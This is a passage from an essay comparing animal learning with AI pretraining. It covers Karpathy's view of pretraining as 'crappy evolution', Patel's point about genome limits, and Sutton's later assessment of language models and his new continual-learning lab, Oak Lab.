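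Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied within a week in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agrees that animals don't learn by copying labelled examples, but denies that they start from nothing. Like Zador, he points to newborn animals. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program does. Evolution has already provided most of what it needs. AI developers are not going to run evolution again, but they can train a network on a huge number of internet documents, which also gives it a useful starting point. As Karpathy puts it, "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He considers the result less like an animal than a "ghost", an imperfect copy of what people have written.

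The zebra is a strong example, but it doesn't show that evolution and pretraining supply the same thing. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel brought up the limit on how much information a genome can hold and suggested that evolution provides a way of learning, while pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy accepted the limit but replied that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds circuits for learning and solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects holds the models back, and keep only what he calls the "cognitive core".

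If Karpathy is right, text can replace some of what evolution did in the animal stage as well as what culture did in the human one. That would explain how AI learned mathematics without first gaining the abilities of a squirrel. It would also mean that we can't tell from the record whether the animal stage was hard, because developers bypassed part of it.

Sutton has since given language more credit. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, he calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that nobody had expected, and puts the skilful use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His other criticisms haven't changed. The main one is that a model's connections stop changing once its developers release it, so it can't go on learning from experience. He also says that AI still can't learn for itself how the world works and then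 plan with that knowledge, whereas in Go and mathematics people supply the rules.

Sutton left the company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns as it goes, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a system with a trillion adjustable numbers that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton told a conference that month that general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

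Brooks and Sutton both expect the higher faculties to come fairly easily to a machine that already learns and acts like an animal. Nobody has built such a machine yet, so their prediction is untested. Oak Lab's project could provide evidence about it, which language models can't.
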